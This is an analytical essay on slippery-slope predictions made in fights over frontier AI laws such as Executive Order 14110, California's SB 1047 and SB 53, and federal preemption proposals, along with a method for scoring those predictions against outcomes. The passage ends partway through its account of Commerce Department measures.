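# Slippery-slope claims in fights over frontier AI legislation and how they fared

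## The claims and the laws they were made about

Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have tried to impose legal duties on the developers of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Much of the argument has been about where those duties would lead. Opponents have predicted that a duty to report, or to write a safety plan, would grow into a system of government permission, a ban on models that anyone can download, or state control of the technology. From 2025, when Congress took up proposals to override state AI laws, supporters of regulation predicted that the states would lose their power over AI and that no one would regulate it in their place.

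One early prediction came at a House subcommittee hearing on 21 March 2024 about President Biden's Executive Order 14110. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law for securing goods needed for national defense, to make developers of the largest models report to the Commerce Department. The chair, Nancy Mace, asked whether the same justification could be used in future to demand sensitive plans and data from firms in any emerging technology. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, replied that the order offered no limiting principle, so he expected that "people will continue to walk down this road". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, answered yes and called that a reason to avoid using the act this way (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, *White House Overreach on AI*, hearing transcript,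 2024).

The claim is that the reporting duty could lead to a government that can demand the confidential plans of any technology firm it likes. The argument rests on legal precedent. Once one president has read the Defense Production Act as a power to collect information about AI, the next can read it the same way for something else, and nothing in the order limits how far he can go. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the Democrats' witness, challenged the argument from precedent. She said Biden had used the act because Congress had passed nothing, and that the problem would go away if Congress set some parameters.

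### What makes it a slippery-slope claim

A slippery-slope claim is a prediction that a first measure, acceptable in itself, will make a worse later measure more likely. The fullest account of how this can happen is *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), by the legal scholar Eugene Volokh. It covers every case where decision A, which you might like, materially raises the probability that other people will bring about decision B, which you oppose. Because other people make the later decision, a legislator may see a clear line between reporting and licensing, but that line is no use if the next legislature declines to draw it there.

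Volokh lists six ways gun registration might lead to confiscation. Registration might lead people to see gun ownership as a privilege, seem too small a step to resist, or give gun-control supporters political momentum. It might also discourage people from buying guns, leaving fewer voters opposed to confiscation. Finally, it might help the police identify which houses to search and give them legal grounds to search them. Volokh finds only these last two mechanisms fairly plausible for guns. They apply fairly well to AI because a reporting requirement also creates a register. Executive Order 14110 required reports on the location and total computing power of large clusters, and a government that wanted to license training would need that list. Reporting could therefore lead to licensing, but this isn't evidence that it has done so anywhere.

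Some philosophers define the term more strictly. Mayo's *The Role Of Slippery Slope Arguments In Public Policy Debates* starts from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's view that anyone who makes such an argument implicitly grants that the first measure is unobjectionable. Hardly anyone in the AI fights granted that. Chilson, for example, told the same hearing that the president had no authority to impose the reporting duty. A more workable test is whether the argument would still worry someone who tolerated the first measure. Chilson's would, because a person content for the Commerce Department to see test results in 2024 might still not want a later president to have the same power over every other industry.

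Schauer also distinguished slippery-slope arguments from objections to "added authority", which oppose a decision-maker's assuming a power, regardless of how it is used. For example, if a court rules that six jurors are enough, one can object that courts should not set the size of juries, whatever one thinks of six. Mayo replies that people object to the extra power because they expect worse uses of it later, which makes the objection a slippery-slope argument. That seems right, and it closely fits the dispute over the Defense Production Act.

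Two other complaints often accompany slippery-slope claims, and each needs a different kind of evidence. One is that a measure does harm as it stands. In the summer of 2024, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote to the California state senator Scott Wiener that his AI safety bill, SB 1047, would hinder innovation and investment and weaken the country's technological lead. That could come true without any later law. The other complaint is that the text already does what critics fear. Twenty state attorneys general argued in February 2024 that the Defense Production Act lets the government promote production but not act as a gatekeeper. If they were right, Biden's order was unlawful on the day he signed it. That claim can be tested by reading the statute.

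Advocates seldom keep these kinds of claims apart. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* warns that compliance costs could drive businesses out of California, a claim of direct harm. It also reads the bill as requiring developers to guarantee, before training began, that nobody could misuse their models, a claim about the text. It concedes that the bill banned no existing open-source model, yet calls it "a gradual legislated phasing out" of open-source AI near the frontier. That last claim resembles a slippery-slope claim but is borderline, because on the coalition's reasoning the bill's own liability rules would cause the phasing out, with no second decision by anybody. It would become a slippery-slope claim if somebody added a further step, such as a later legislature tightening the rules.

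The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), a copy of the same text, dates from June, when the coalition was objecting to criminal liability and to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. By September the legislature had dropped that office and the criminal penalties for perjury, so the letter's claims are better checked against the bill as it stood in June than against the final version.

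### The measures

Most of the claims concern the following measures.

| Measure | Date | In one line |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | 30 October 2023 | Developers of the largest models report training plans, security and test results to the Commerce Department |
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Developers of the costliest models take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut models down, and hire yearly auditors |
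| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose AI models | Duties from August 2025 | Developers document their models; those with the largest models also assess and reduce serious risks |
| Moratorium on state AI laws (US Congress) | 2025 | No state AI regulation for ten years; the Senate struck it out |
| SB 53 (California) | Signed 29 September 2025 | Large developers publish safety frameworks; all frontier developers report serious incidents |
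| Executive Order 14365 (US) | 11 December 2025 | A Justice Department task force challenges state AI laws in court |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft (US House) | 4 June 2026 | Federal duties on catastrophic risk, and a three-year bar on state laws about model development |
| Senate draft | September 2026 | A duty of care for AI firms, federal power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws |

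Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, describes California's SB 1047 as unusual among state AI bills because it regulated how companies develop a model as well as what the model puts out. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, Wiener introduced SB 53, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as a pared-down successor without the shutdown, pre-training and audit requirements. According to the notes to the US Code on the legal site Counsel Stack, Executive Order 14110 was revoked on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump returned to office.

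### Thresholds, open weights, licensing and preemption

Any law on frontier models has to say which models it covers, and most do so by the amount of computation used in training. This is counted in FLOPs, each of which is one operation on decimal numbers. Legal duties begin above a total called the compute threshold. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) set it at 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. SB 53 also uses 10^26, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. The EU's threshold for its stricter duties is ten times lower, at 10^25, a comparison the online reference Longterm Wiki also makes.

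The order required owners to report any computing cluster with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. Running at peak speed, such a cluster would reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, and the European threshold in about 28 hours. Real training runs take longer because they reach only part of the peak speed.

Compute is a convenient measure for legislators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do, but it is a rough proxy for danger. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous as large ones, and that a law aimed at size could give the public "a false sense of security". SB 1047 applied only to models that also cost more than $100 million to train. The R Street coalition worried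 that, because the price of compute falls quickly, a rival could train a model six months later and escape the rules that still bound the first company.

Open weights raise a separate difficulty. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Executive Order 14110 acknowledged substantial benefits to innovation but also substantial security risks, because users can remove the safeguards. The developer cannot recall the copies. A law that makes developers answer for misuse, or keep the ability to shut a model down, therefore affects a company that publishes its weights differently from one that keeps the model on its own servers. California's legislature recognized this and amended SB 1047 so that key requirements, including the shutdown duty, applied only to models the developer controlled.

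Licensing means that nobody may legally train or release a model without government permission. Reporting is less strict because the company only has to inform the government and can then proceed as planned. Neither Executive Order 14110 nor either of the California bills required a license, so licensing appears in this debate as a feared result. A government can also gain much the same control without a licensing law, through pressure or other legal powers. This de facto licensing makes it harder to judge whether a prediction of licensing came true.

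Preemption is when federal law overrides state law. Congress can replace state rules with a national one, or it can forbid states to regulate without setting a rule of its own. The ten-year moratorium proposed in 2025 would have done the second. According to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1, and Congress then declined to put a similar provision into the annual defense bill. A president cannot repeal a state law by decree, so Executive Order 14365 instead set up a task force to argue in federal court that state AI laws burden interstate commerce or conflict with federal law (The Next Web, 2026).

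The 2026 drafts paired preemption with federal duties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) names the House sponsors as Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their draft would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The Senate draft goes further. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it combines an override of state laws with a federal power to stop a model's release. The Senate draft therefore includes something each side had warned about.

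### Who warned of what

Free-market institutes made many of the early predictions in Washington. At the March 2024 hearing, Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute described the executive order as a shift towards the "permissioned" approach more common in Europe, and said that power once given to the administrative state "is unlikely to be returned". Thierer thought other parts of the order, on algorithmic discrimination and the Federal Trade Commission, would "open the door to a new regulatory regime". Both feared that innovators would have to ask permission first. Thierer also wanted Congress to preempt state and local AI laws, a remedy close to the one that supporters of regulation would soon fear.

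The trade association NetChoice and its co-signatories feared that SB 1047 would lead to European-style AI regulation. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) cites an EU official, Gerard de Graaf, as calling the bill essential to aligning California's AI policy with Europe's. The signatories also complain that some of the bill's mandates exceed those of the EU AI Act. These two points are hard to reconcile, because a bill already stricter than Europe's law is hardly a first step towards it.

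Venture investors, including Andreessen Horowitz, mostly argued that SB 1047 would do direct harm, but some also distrusted the people behind it. Fortune (2024) quotes Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, dismissing a list of the bill's backers with "EA just doing EA things". EA is effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in the risk that AI could destroy humanity. Tan's remark does not address the bill's text, but Volokh thinks it can make some sense to presume against small proposals from groups known to want bigger ones.

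Open-source developers feared dependence on a few closed models. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, warned that the bill's burdens would limit startups' access to advanced models and increase reliance on proprietary systems. Kohler reports that the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li thought few people would build on a model its maker might have to switch off. Wiener answered that he valued open models too and had amended the bill to address such concerns.

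AI companies disagreed about SB 1047. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, predicting it would harm innovation and competitiveness, and OpenAI added that national security risks were a federal matter. Anthropic suggested amendments, got some of them, and gave the bill measured support. It worried that neither the market nor Congress would deal with catastrophic risk in time.

*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, calls the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world. In TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, Wiener called it a setback for the oversight of "massive corporations". Once federal preemption was proposed, supporters of regulation could make a slippery-slope argument of their own. The Center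 for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, held that the 2025 moratorium would have blocked most AI laws in any state it applied to, and noted that Senator Ted Cruz had already promised to bring it back. Loyola University Chicago's *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws* describes how the federal government threatens state laws before Congress has enacted a replacement, leaving a gap where the only enforceable rules used to be.

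Route Fifty's *Trump plans to sign order preempting state AI laws* (2025) reproduces a December 2025 post in which Trump wrote that no company could be expected to collect "50 Approvals" for each new thing it wanted to do. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires no approval. Trump was complaining about state laws as if they already required licensing in fifty states, but this was a fear about where they might lead.

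State officials had reasons to distrust Washington whichever party was in charge. The twenty attorneys general attacked Biden's order as an attempt to "centralize government control over an emerging technology". When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did nothing. The Next Web reports that the Trump White House opposed a Republican state legislator's frontier bill, which had a 10^26 threshold and a $1 million cap on penalties. The legislator said it was especially important to stand up for states' rights while a fellow Republican was in power, to show that the principle was not partisan.

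## How to score a prediction about where a law will lead

Neil Chilson's forecast that people would "continue to walk down this road" is almost impossible to prove wrong because he gave no date and did not say where the road led. Many slippery-slope claims about AI laws have the same problem. The people who make them can later cite any new rule as proof, while their opponents can reply that the worst has not happened yet. Scoring such a claim fairly requires restating it in a form that could be proved wrong.

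Scoring a slippery-slope claim requires checking separately whether the feared result happened and whether the first measure helped to cause it, because the result can happen without the measure contributing to it.

### From a speech to a verdict

Scoring a prediction starts with a dated primary document, such as a hearing transcript or a letter to a legislator. Later recollections are a poor substitute because knowing what happened next changes how people remember their warnings. The date also shows which draft of a bill the speaker was discussing.

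The next step is to restate the claim so that it could turn out false. A fair restatement of Chilson's forecast is that a president will use the Defense Production Act to demand confidential plans or data from firms in some field other than AI. Anyone can look up whether that has happened. The restatement should be as strong as the original. "The government will nationalize AI companies" would overstate Chilson's forecast and make it too easy to refute, while "more regulation" would be too vague to refute at all. If a speaker's words support two readings, each should be scored separately, because anyone scoring these claims in December 2026 already knows how things turned out and will be tempted to pick the reading that gives the answer they want.

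Then comes a deadline. If the speaker named one, it applies. Otherwise the cutoff is December 2026.

The outcome check is based on statutes in force, signed orders, court rulings and what officials can be shown to have done. A draft bill is weaker evidence, because it shows only that somebody wants the feared result. The Senate draft of September 2026, which includes a power to block unsafe models, is an example.

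The hardest part is checking whether the first law led to the later one. Volokh wanted to include case studies of real slippery slopes in his article, but gave up the idea because it is generally very hard to tell whether one legal change caused another or the second would have happened anyway.

Lawyers have met the same difficulty in the debate over euthanasia. Opponents predict that letting doctors end the lives of patients who ask will lead them to do the same to patients who have not asked, and they usually cite the Netherlands. The US Supreme Court drew on the Dutch experience in 1997 when it upheld state bans on assisted suicide. Lewis (2007), in *The Empirical Slippery Slope from Voluntary to Non-Voluntary Euthanasia*, objects that the court never investigated whether the Dutch rules had anything to do with the abuses, or whether abuses were more common there than elsewhere. Lewis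 found no evidence that the rate was higher in the Netherlands than in other Western countries.

Both questions apply to AI. If federal officials come to control the release of models, the questions are whether they used anything left over from Executive Order 14110, and whether governments that never had such an order also came to control releases. The comparison between countries is weaker for AI than for euthanasia, because few countries have any frontier developers to control.

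Some evidence can rule out a proposed route from one measure to a later one. If the first measure had already lapsed and nobody reused its data, staff or legal reasoning, it is hard to see how it caused what came later. Other evidence comes close to proof, such as a later order that cites the earlier one as its legal basis. Most evidence is weaker. For example, a senator who voted for both measures might have voted for the second without the first. The person making the claim has the burden of proof, so showing that one measure followed another is not enough for the top verdict. This standard is a little harsh on claims about public attitudes, which can shift without leaving documents.

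The five possible verdicts, with the test for each, are as follows.

| Verdict | Test |
|---|---|
| Borne out by the predicted route | The feared result happened by the deadline, and there is good evidence that the first measure helped to cause it in the way the claim said |
| Borne out by another route | The feared result happened by the deadline, but the evidence points to other causes or does not connect it to the first measure |
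| Partly borne out | A narrower or weaker version of the feared result happened by the deadline |
| Not borne out so far | The first measure took effect, and the feared result has not happened |
| Cannot be scored | The first measure never took effect, or the claim is too vague to fail |

"Borne out by another route" is a mixed result. The person correctly predicted where policy was going, but they were urging people to defeat a particular measure, and defeating it might not have prevented that outcome.

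### What each mechanism would look like in AI law

Four of Volokh's mechanisms are useful for checking how one AI measure might lead to another. The first measure can lower the cost of the next step, change attitudes, change who has political power, or give one side momentum.

His example of lower costs is a plan to put video cameras on street lamps. Suppose 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it. Suppose also that 30% of each of the last two groups think any system costs too much. A vote on the full system would fail, with 42% in favor, but plain cameras would pass with 56%. A few years later, when the cameras are up, somebody proposes adding face recognition at no extra cost, and all 60% vote for it. The city ends up with a system it would have rejected at the outset, even though nobody has changed their mind about privacy.

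In AI law, the counterparts of the cameras are a register of large computing clusters, an office whose staff can test models, and a working legal definition of a frontier model. If a later licensing scheme relied on any of these, the first measure made that scheme cheaper to set up. If officials built the scheme from scratch, or used a power unrelated to the earlier law, this mechanism did not operate. An earlier measure can also reduce the legal risk of a later one, so the argument from precedent about the Defense Production Act belongs here too.

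A law can change attitudes because people treat it as evidence of what is right. Most voters haven't studied a subject like drug policy, so they assume that Congress had reasons for what it did. Volokh cites a survey in which support for race preferences in federal contracting was 43%, but 57% among people who had learned that Congress had enacted them. He conjectures that the effect is strongest where the subject seems to need expertise and few people hold firm views, which describes AI regulation fairly well. He also expects it to be weaker where the public distrusts the legislation as a deal for special interests, which is how critics often describe AI laws.

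The best evidence for this mechanism would be an experiment of the same kind, in which pollsters told half their respondents that developers must already report to the government and then asked everyone about licensing. A rise in support for licensing after a reporting law passed would be much weaker evidence, because the public might have grown more worried about AI itself.

To show how a law can shift political power, Volokh imagines a country split evenly between gun owners, who oppose a handgun ban by 80% to 20%, and non-owners, who favor one by 75% to 25%. The ban loses, with 52.5% against. Then a law requiring costly safety classes discourages new buyers until owners make up 40% of the public. The ban now wins with 53%, though neither group has changed its views.

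An AI law could shift the balance in the same way if it drove out the developers most likely to oppose the next one, or if it created a profession that earned its income from compliance work. The auditors that SB 1047 called for would have had a financial interest in keeping and extending the rules. SB 53 creates no such group. Evidence of this mechanism would include people whose jobs came from the first law testifying for the second, or former opponents having left the state or the business.

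Momentum concerns how strong a movement looks, which may differ from how strong it is. Legislators don't know how much a vote will hurt them politically, so they judge by the last fight. When the House passed the Brady Bill, a gun-control measure, in 1991, Representative Charles Schumer said that the National Rifle Association's hold on Congress had broken. The Senate's lopsided vote against the moratorium on state AI laws could have had a similar effect on legislators who had feared the AI industry. Good evidence of momentum would be a legislator who changed sides and gave an earlier vote as the reason, or a rush of donations to the winners.

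Volokh suggests that a deal that gives both sides something should create no momentum for either, because neither appears to have lost. The two federal drafts of 2026, which pair duties with preemption, are roughly this kind of deal. A prediction that either draft would lead to something worse would therefore be stronger if it relied on one of the other mechanisms.

A first measure can also make the feared result less likely. Gun registration might energize gun owners, or it might work so badly that voters lose patience with gun control. An AI reporting law that produced a lot of useless paperwork could discredit licensing in the same way. Volokh cautions that he did not look closely at decisions by presidents and agencies, though he thinks much of his analysis may apply to them. Several of the AI claims concern executive orders, where one person can take the next step, so shifts in voting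 blocs matter less than in a legislature.

### A worked example with probabilities

Weather forecasters had to settle long ago what counts as a good prediction. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was troubled that forecasters were "playing the system", announcing whatever would score well instead of what they believed. His remedy was to score the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. In the simple form now common, the score is

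(f − o)²

where f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Brier's own version adds the squared gaps for the event and for its failure to happen, which doubles the figures below.

Under this rule, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, which is 0.21. Claiming certainty instead would raise the expected score to 0.30, which is worse.

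Suppose a critic of AI regulation gives each of two predictions a 70% chance of coming true by the end of 2026. The first is that Congress will pass a federal licensing statute, and the second is that federal officials will decide when a frontier model is released. If Congress passes no such statute but officials take control of releases anyway, which the release controls of 2026 make a serious possibility, the first prediction scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 and the second scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.

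The critic made both predictions out of the same fear, but the first scores more than five times worse than the second. Opponents and allies can therefore make the critic look foolish or farsighted by quoting only the prediction that suits them. The average score is 0.29, slightly worse than the 0.25 anyone would get by answering 50% to both.

The second prediction should also have had a higher probability than the first, because a licensing statute is only one way officials could come to decide on releases. By giving both 70%, the critic in effect said that control would come by statute or not at all, which was the mistake in this example. The Brier score doesn't reveal that mistake. It also doesn't measure causes, so the second prediction would score 0.09 even if no earlier AI law had played any part.

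Advocates rarely attach probabilities to their warnings, and inventing some would be unfair, so the verdicts on real claims have to be in words. There is also no baseline for these claims, because nobody has a record of how often reporting laws turn into licensing laws. In Brier's illustration, the baseline is how often it rained, which was on 3 occasions out of 10. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42 on Brier's doubled scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, which shows some skill.

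### Vetoes, warnings, short records and remembered claims

Nobody can observe what a vetoed bill would have led to, so a claim about the later effects of SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, gets "cannot be scored" however events turn out. If the feared result happens anyway, that shows only that it could happen without the bill. A later law with some of the same duties may offer a partial test, but of a different claim. SB 53 lacks the shutdown duty that most alarmed open-source developers, so an uneventful first year under SB 53 does little to show that their fears about SB 1047 were mistaken. A veto can also affect later legislation. Volokh notes that blocking a modest measure can make a harsher one more likely if it enrages a public that thinks something must be done.

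Warnings can also prevent what they predict. Volokh has heard people who mostly disagree with the American Civil Liberties Union say they are glad it exists, because its vigilance often helps stop sensible regulations from growing into broader prohibitions. But anyone whose prediction failed could claim that the warning prevented the result, so the claim deserves weight only where a document shows that the warning had an effect, such as an amendment whose sponsor gives the complaint as a reason. Senator Wiener, for example, said that he had changed SB 1047 to address the concerns of open-source developers. Such a document belongs beside the verdict as an explanation, but it doesn't change the verdict, because the feared result still did not happen.

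Two or three years is also a short time in the life of a law. Volokh's possible examples took much longer. Congress banned employment discrimination by race, sex and religion in 1964, by age in 1967 and by disability in 1990, and he finds it hard to imagine the later bans without the first. Someone who had predicted that the first ban would lead to others, and scored that prediction in 1966, would have found no new federal ban. As of December 2026, Executive Order 14110 is just over three years old, and SB 53 has been law for about fourteen months. This is why the fourth verdict includes the words "so far". People who said the danger was immediate can still fairly be judged on this short record. A short record can also make a prediction look more accurate than it is, since a control that officials imposed in 2026 may be gone by 2028.

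The last difficulty is that the claims people remember are not a fair sample. Cato Unbound, an online magazine of the Cato Institute, describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided this problem. He collected some 28,000 predictions from experts, waited, and checked them all. The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than simple formulas that predicted more of the same. Nobody did this for AI legislation in 2023. Only letters, hearings and articles survive, and people tend to quote the warnings that later looked prophetic or absurd.

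It helps to collect claims from documents written before the outcome, to include dull claims and claims from both opponents and supporters of regulation, and to count a coalition letter once, however many organizations signed or posted it. The collection still won't be a random sample, so a percentage of correct predictions for either side would mean very little. Tetlock's formulas do suggest a sensible standard of comparison, though. Most bills fail and most laws stay roughly as they are for a few years, so a person who predicted in 2023 that little would change had good odds of being right. An advocate who foresaw a specific change and how it would come about deserves more credit than one who said only that a feared law would not pass.

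## Reporting duties and the prediction of licensing, 2023 to January 2025

Executive Order 14110 is a useful test of the licensing prediction because, unlike SB 1047, it took effect. Several critics published their predictions within days of the signing, and the order stayed in force for just under fifteen months before President Trump revoked it.

### What section 4.2 required

Section 4.2 of the order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. The order's definition, reproduced by CNAS (2023), a national security think tank, covers broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. In practice, a compute threshold of 10^26 operations determined who had to report until Commerce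 wrote its own technical test.

According to the Federal Register text, companies had to describe their current and planned training runs and how they protected them against sophisticated attackers. They had to report who owned and held a model's weights and how they guarded the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and what they had done about any problems found. NIST, the federal standards agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and self-replication. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report separately.

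Some critics described a heavier burden than Section 4.2 imposed. At the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability hearing of 21 March 2024, Nancy Mace said that firms would have to share their "crown jewel secrets" daily, and Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute said that developers would have to submit to red-teaming run by the government. The section required companies to say who held the weights, but not to hand them over. Companies also had to report test results, but the government did not run the tests. Government-run testing would have been closer to licensing than a duty to report results.

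Section 4.2 has no waiting period or standard that a model must pass, and it gives no official the power to refuse a release. Columbia Journalism Review, however, wrote that companies would have to share test results before releasing a model.

Section 4.2 also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The companies would also have to make their foreign resellers check customers' identities. In his message to Congress (U.S. House of Representatives, *House Document 118-75*), Biden based these duties on an existing national emergency over cyberattacks, not on the Defense Production Act.

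### The legal objection

A president generally needs a statute to impose duties on private companies, and Congress had passed none about frontier models. The Defense Production Act seemed to supply the authority. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, quotes the passage of the act that most plausibly supports section 4.2. That passage lets the president demand information, reports and access to company records where he needs them to carry out the act, and collect information for studies of an industry's capabilities.

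Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute thought this was not enough. In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Chilson (2024) argued that the act exists to increase production in an emergency, while section 4.2 imposed continuing duties that would discourage production if they had any effect on it. He also saw no emergency, since the United States already led the world in AI. Congress was considering dozens of AI bills, and in his view a president could not use a law about defense supplies to act before it did. The Utah Attorney General, who led the twenty states that objected to the order, made much the same argument about the act.

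Earlier practice weakens the objection a little. Chilson's written testimony acknowledges that officials commonly use the relevant section, 705, to assess an industry's capacity. They do this by questioning companies in the industry, so the government was already collecting business information under the act before 2023. The new element was collecting it to make a product safer. Chilson's acknowledgment is hard to reconcile with his answer when a congressman asked whether anyone had used the act to extract information from companies instead of encouraging production. He said he had heard of a request under Biden's order but knew of no earlier case, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute knew of none at all.

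Mehra's history of the act is also relevant to the prediction. In 1950 "national defense" meant military and atomic energy operations. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Presidents also stretched the act. During the pandemic Trump used it to keep meat-processing plants open, an order Biden left in place, and Biden later used it to speed up the production of baby formula. Mehra considers both uses unlawful. They give some support to Chilson's fear that one president's doubtful use would encourage the next. But Congress made the largest extensions, by amending the definition, and Chilson's fear was about presidents.

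A person could accept the legal objection and reject the prediction of licensing, or the reverse. A lawful reporting duty could lead to licensing, and a court could strike down an unlawful one before it did. Critics who were sure that section 4.2 was illegal therefore had some reason to think it a less dangerous first step. No court ruled on the question before Trump revoked the order, so the legal objection remains untested.

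### Who predicted licensing

Few critics said outright that the order would lead to a federal license for frontier models. R Street Institute's *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage*, which Thierer published on the day of the signing, came close. He warned that the country could end up requiring "bureaucratic permission slips before any new product or service could launch", and thought the order could speed up the move toward such a requirement even if Congress passed nothing. Huddleston told the hearing that even the vague parts of the order signaled that the government expected innovators to seek permission first.

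Thierer expected this result to come mostly from official guidance and less from the reporting duty. He thought agencies would gradually turn voluntary guidelines into "a sort of back-door regulatory regime". His "open the door" remark at the hearing was also about sections of the order other than the reporting duty. He predicted in R Street Institute's *As AI booms, fear spreads that Biden is undercutting U.S. industry* that much AI regulation would happen "off the books".

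Chilson explained in his testimony how advisory documents could acquire legal force without a vote in Congress. If a company says it follows a federal guideline and doesn't, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may sue it for deception. The FTC can also cite published best practices as evidence that a company behaved unfairly, and courts hearing injury claims could adopt NIST's testing standards as the measure of reasonable care.

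One part of the order closely fits Thierer's prediction because it planned to turn voluntary guidance into rules, although it covered critical infrastructure such as power grids and did not apply to frontier developers as such. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to work NIST's voluntary risk framework into safety guidelines for infrastructure operators. Within 240 days of the guidelines' completion, officials were to take steps to "mandate such guidelines, or appropriate portions thereof". If the department met its deadline, the second step was due in late December 2024.

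In their letter of 2 February 2024, quoted by Fox News, the twenty attorneys general complained that the order gave Commerce a "gatekeeping function". They called the reporting requirements "merely a pretext" for finding out who was developing models, supervising the work and pressing developers to suit the administration. They feared that officials would use this control "for political ends", such as censoring answers in the name of fighting disinformation. On their account, officials would gain de facto control without a licensing law.

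People in the industry mostly predicted that the paperwork would grow. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of their comments in a blog post, *Reactions to the Executive Order* (2023). The AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote that governments' reporting requirements "tend to become more burdensome" over time. He did not think the order was stifling startups yet, but he saw it as a step in that direction. Nabeel Qureshi called regulation a "one-way ratchet" and gave the example of institutional review boards, the ethics committees that approve research on human subjects. Press Herald reports that the investor Martin Casado, whose firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had written to Biden, objected to a more direct harm. He said that reporting would itself probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop.

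Some advocates and senators were already proposing licensing when Biden signed the order. Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute had published *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), an open letter to members of Congress, five days earlier, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed a framework that included licenses. Mowshowitz agreed with the investor Paul Graham that the order would help prepare the way for regulating computing power. He welcomed this and hoped that a stricter compliance regime would follow. This support for regulation made the critics' fear reasonable, but it also makes the order's effect harder to trace. If Congress had passed a licensing law in 2025, it might have been acting on these proposals, and might have done so without Biden's order.

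### Contemporaries who doubted the slope

The day after the signing, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani wrote in *What the executive order means for openness in AI* that the order contained no licensing requirements and seemed, on balance, to be good news for open AI development. They opposed licensing, arguing that the government would need ever more intrusive surveillance to enforce it as training a model of a given ability became cheaper. Even so, they thought the new register of training runs "might be a stepping stone for licensing or liability requirements", or might serve purposes more compatible with openness, depending on how the government used it.

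Mowshowitz was impatient with the critics, but he thought slippery-slope arguments were usually valid and that the slippery slope was the right reason to worry about the order. In *On the Executive Order*, a companion post, he called the order a prelude to potential government action, with no rules of substance yet in place. But he did not expect the reports to become a serious burden, because a company with an obviously safe system could report only its compute, data center and standard tests.

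Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution told the hearing that the order was preparation rather than overreach. She expected clearer rules to give companies more certainty and so help them innovate. That addresses the charge that the order would stifle innovation, but not what a later administration might do with the reports.

So the better-informed doubters agreed with the critics that reporting could lead to licensing. The two sides disagreed about how likely that was, and neither gave a probability.

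### What the Commerce Department did next

The first requests may have gone out before the 90 days were up. Chilson told the hearing he had heard that officials asked some companies in mid-December 2023 to start filing. He was puzzled because people had understood that no existing model met the threshold, and he suggested that the officials were relying on the words about an intent to develop such a model. In late January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report. Commerce kept the filings confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much information it collected or how officials used it.

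Three further measures followed.

| Measure | Date | Main requirement | Legal basis | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud rule | Proposed January 2024 | Cloud companies check foreign customers' identities and report their large training runs | Emergency powers over cyberattacks | Not final when Biden left office |
| Reporting rule | Proposed September 2024 | Developers and cluster owners report every quarter | Defense Production Act | Not final when Trump revoked the order |
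| Export rule | Issued January 2025 | Exporters of the most advanced closed model weights need a license | Export-control law | Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it |

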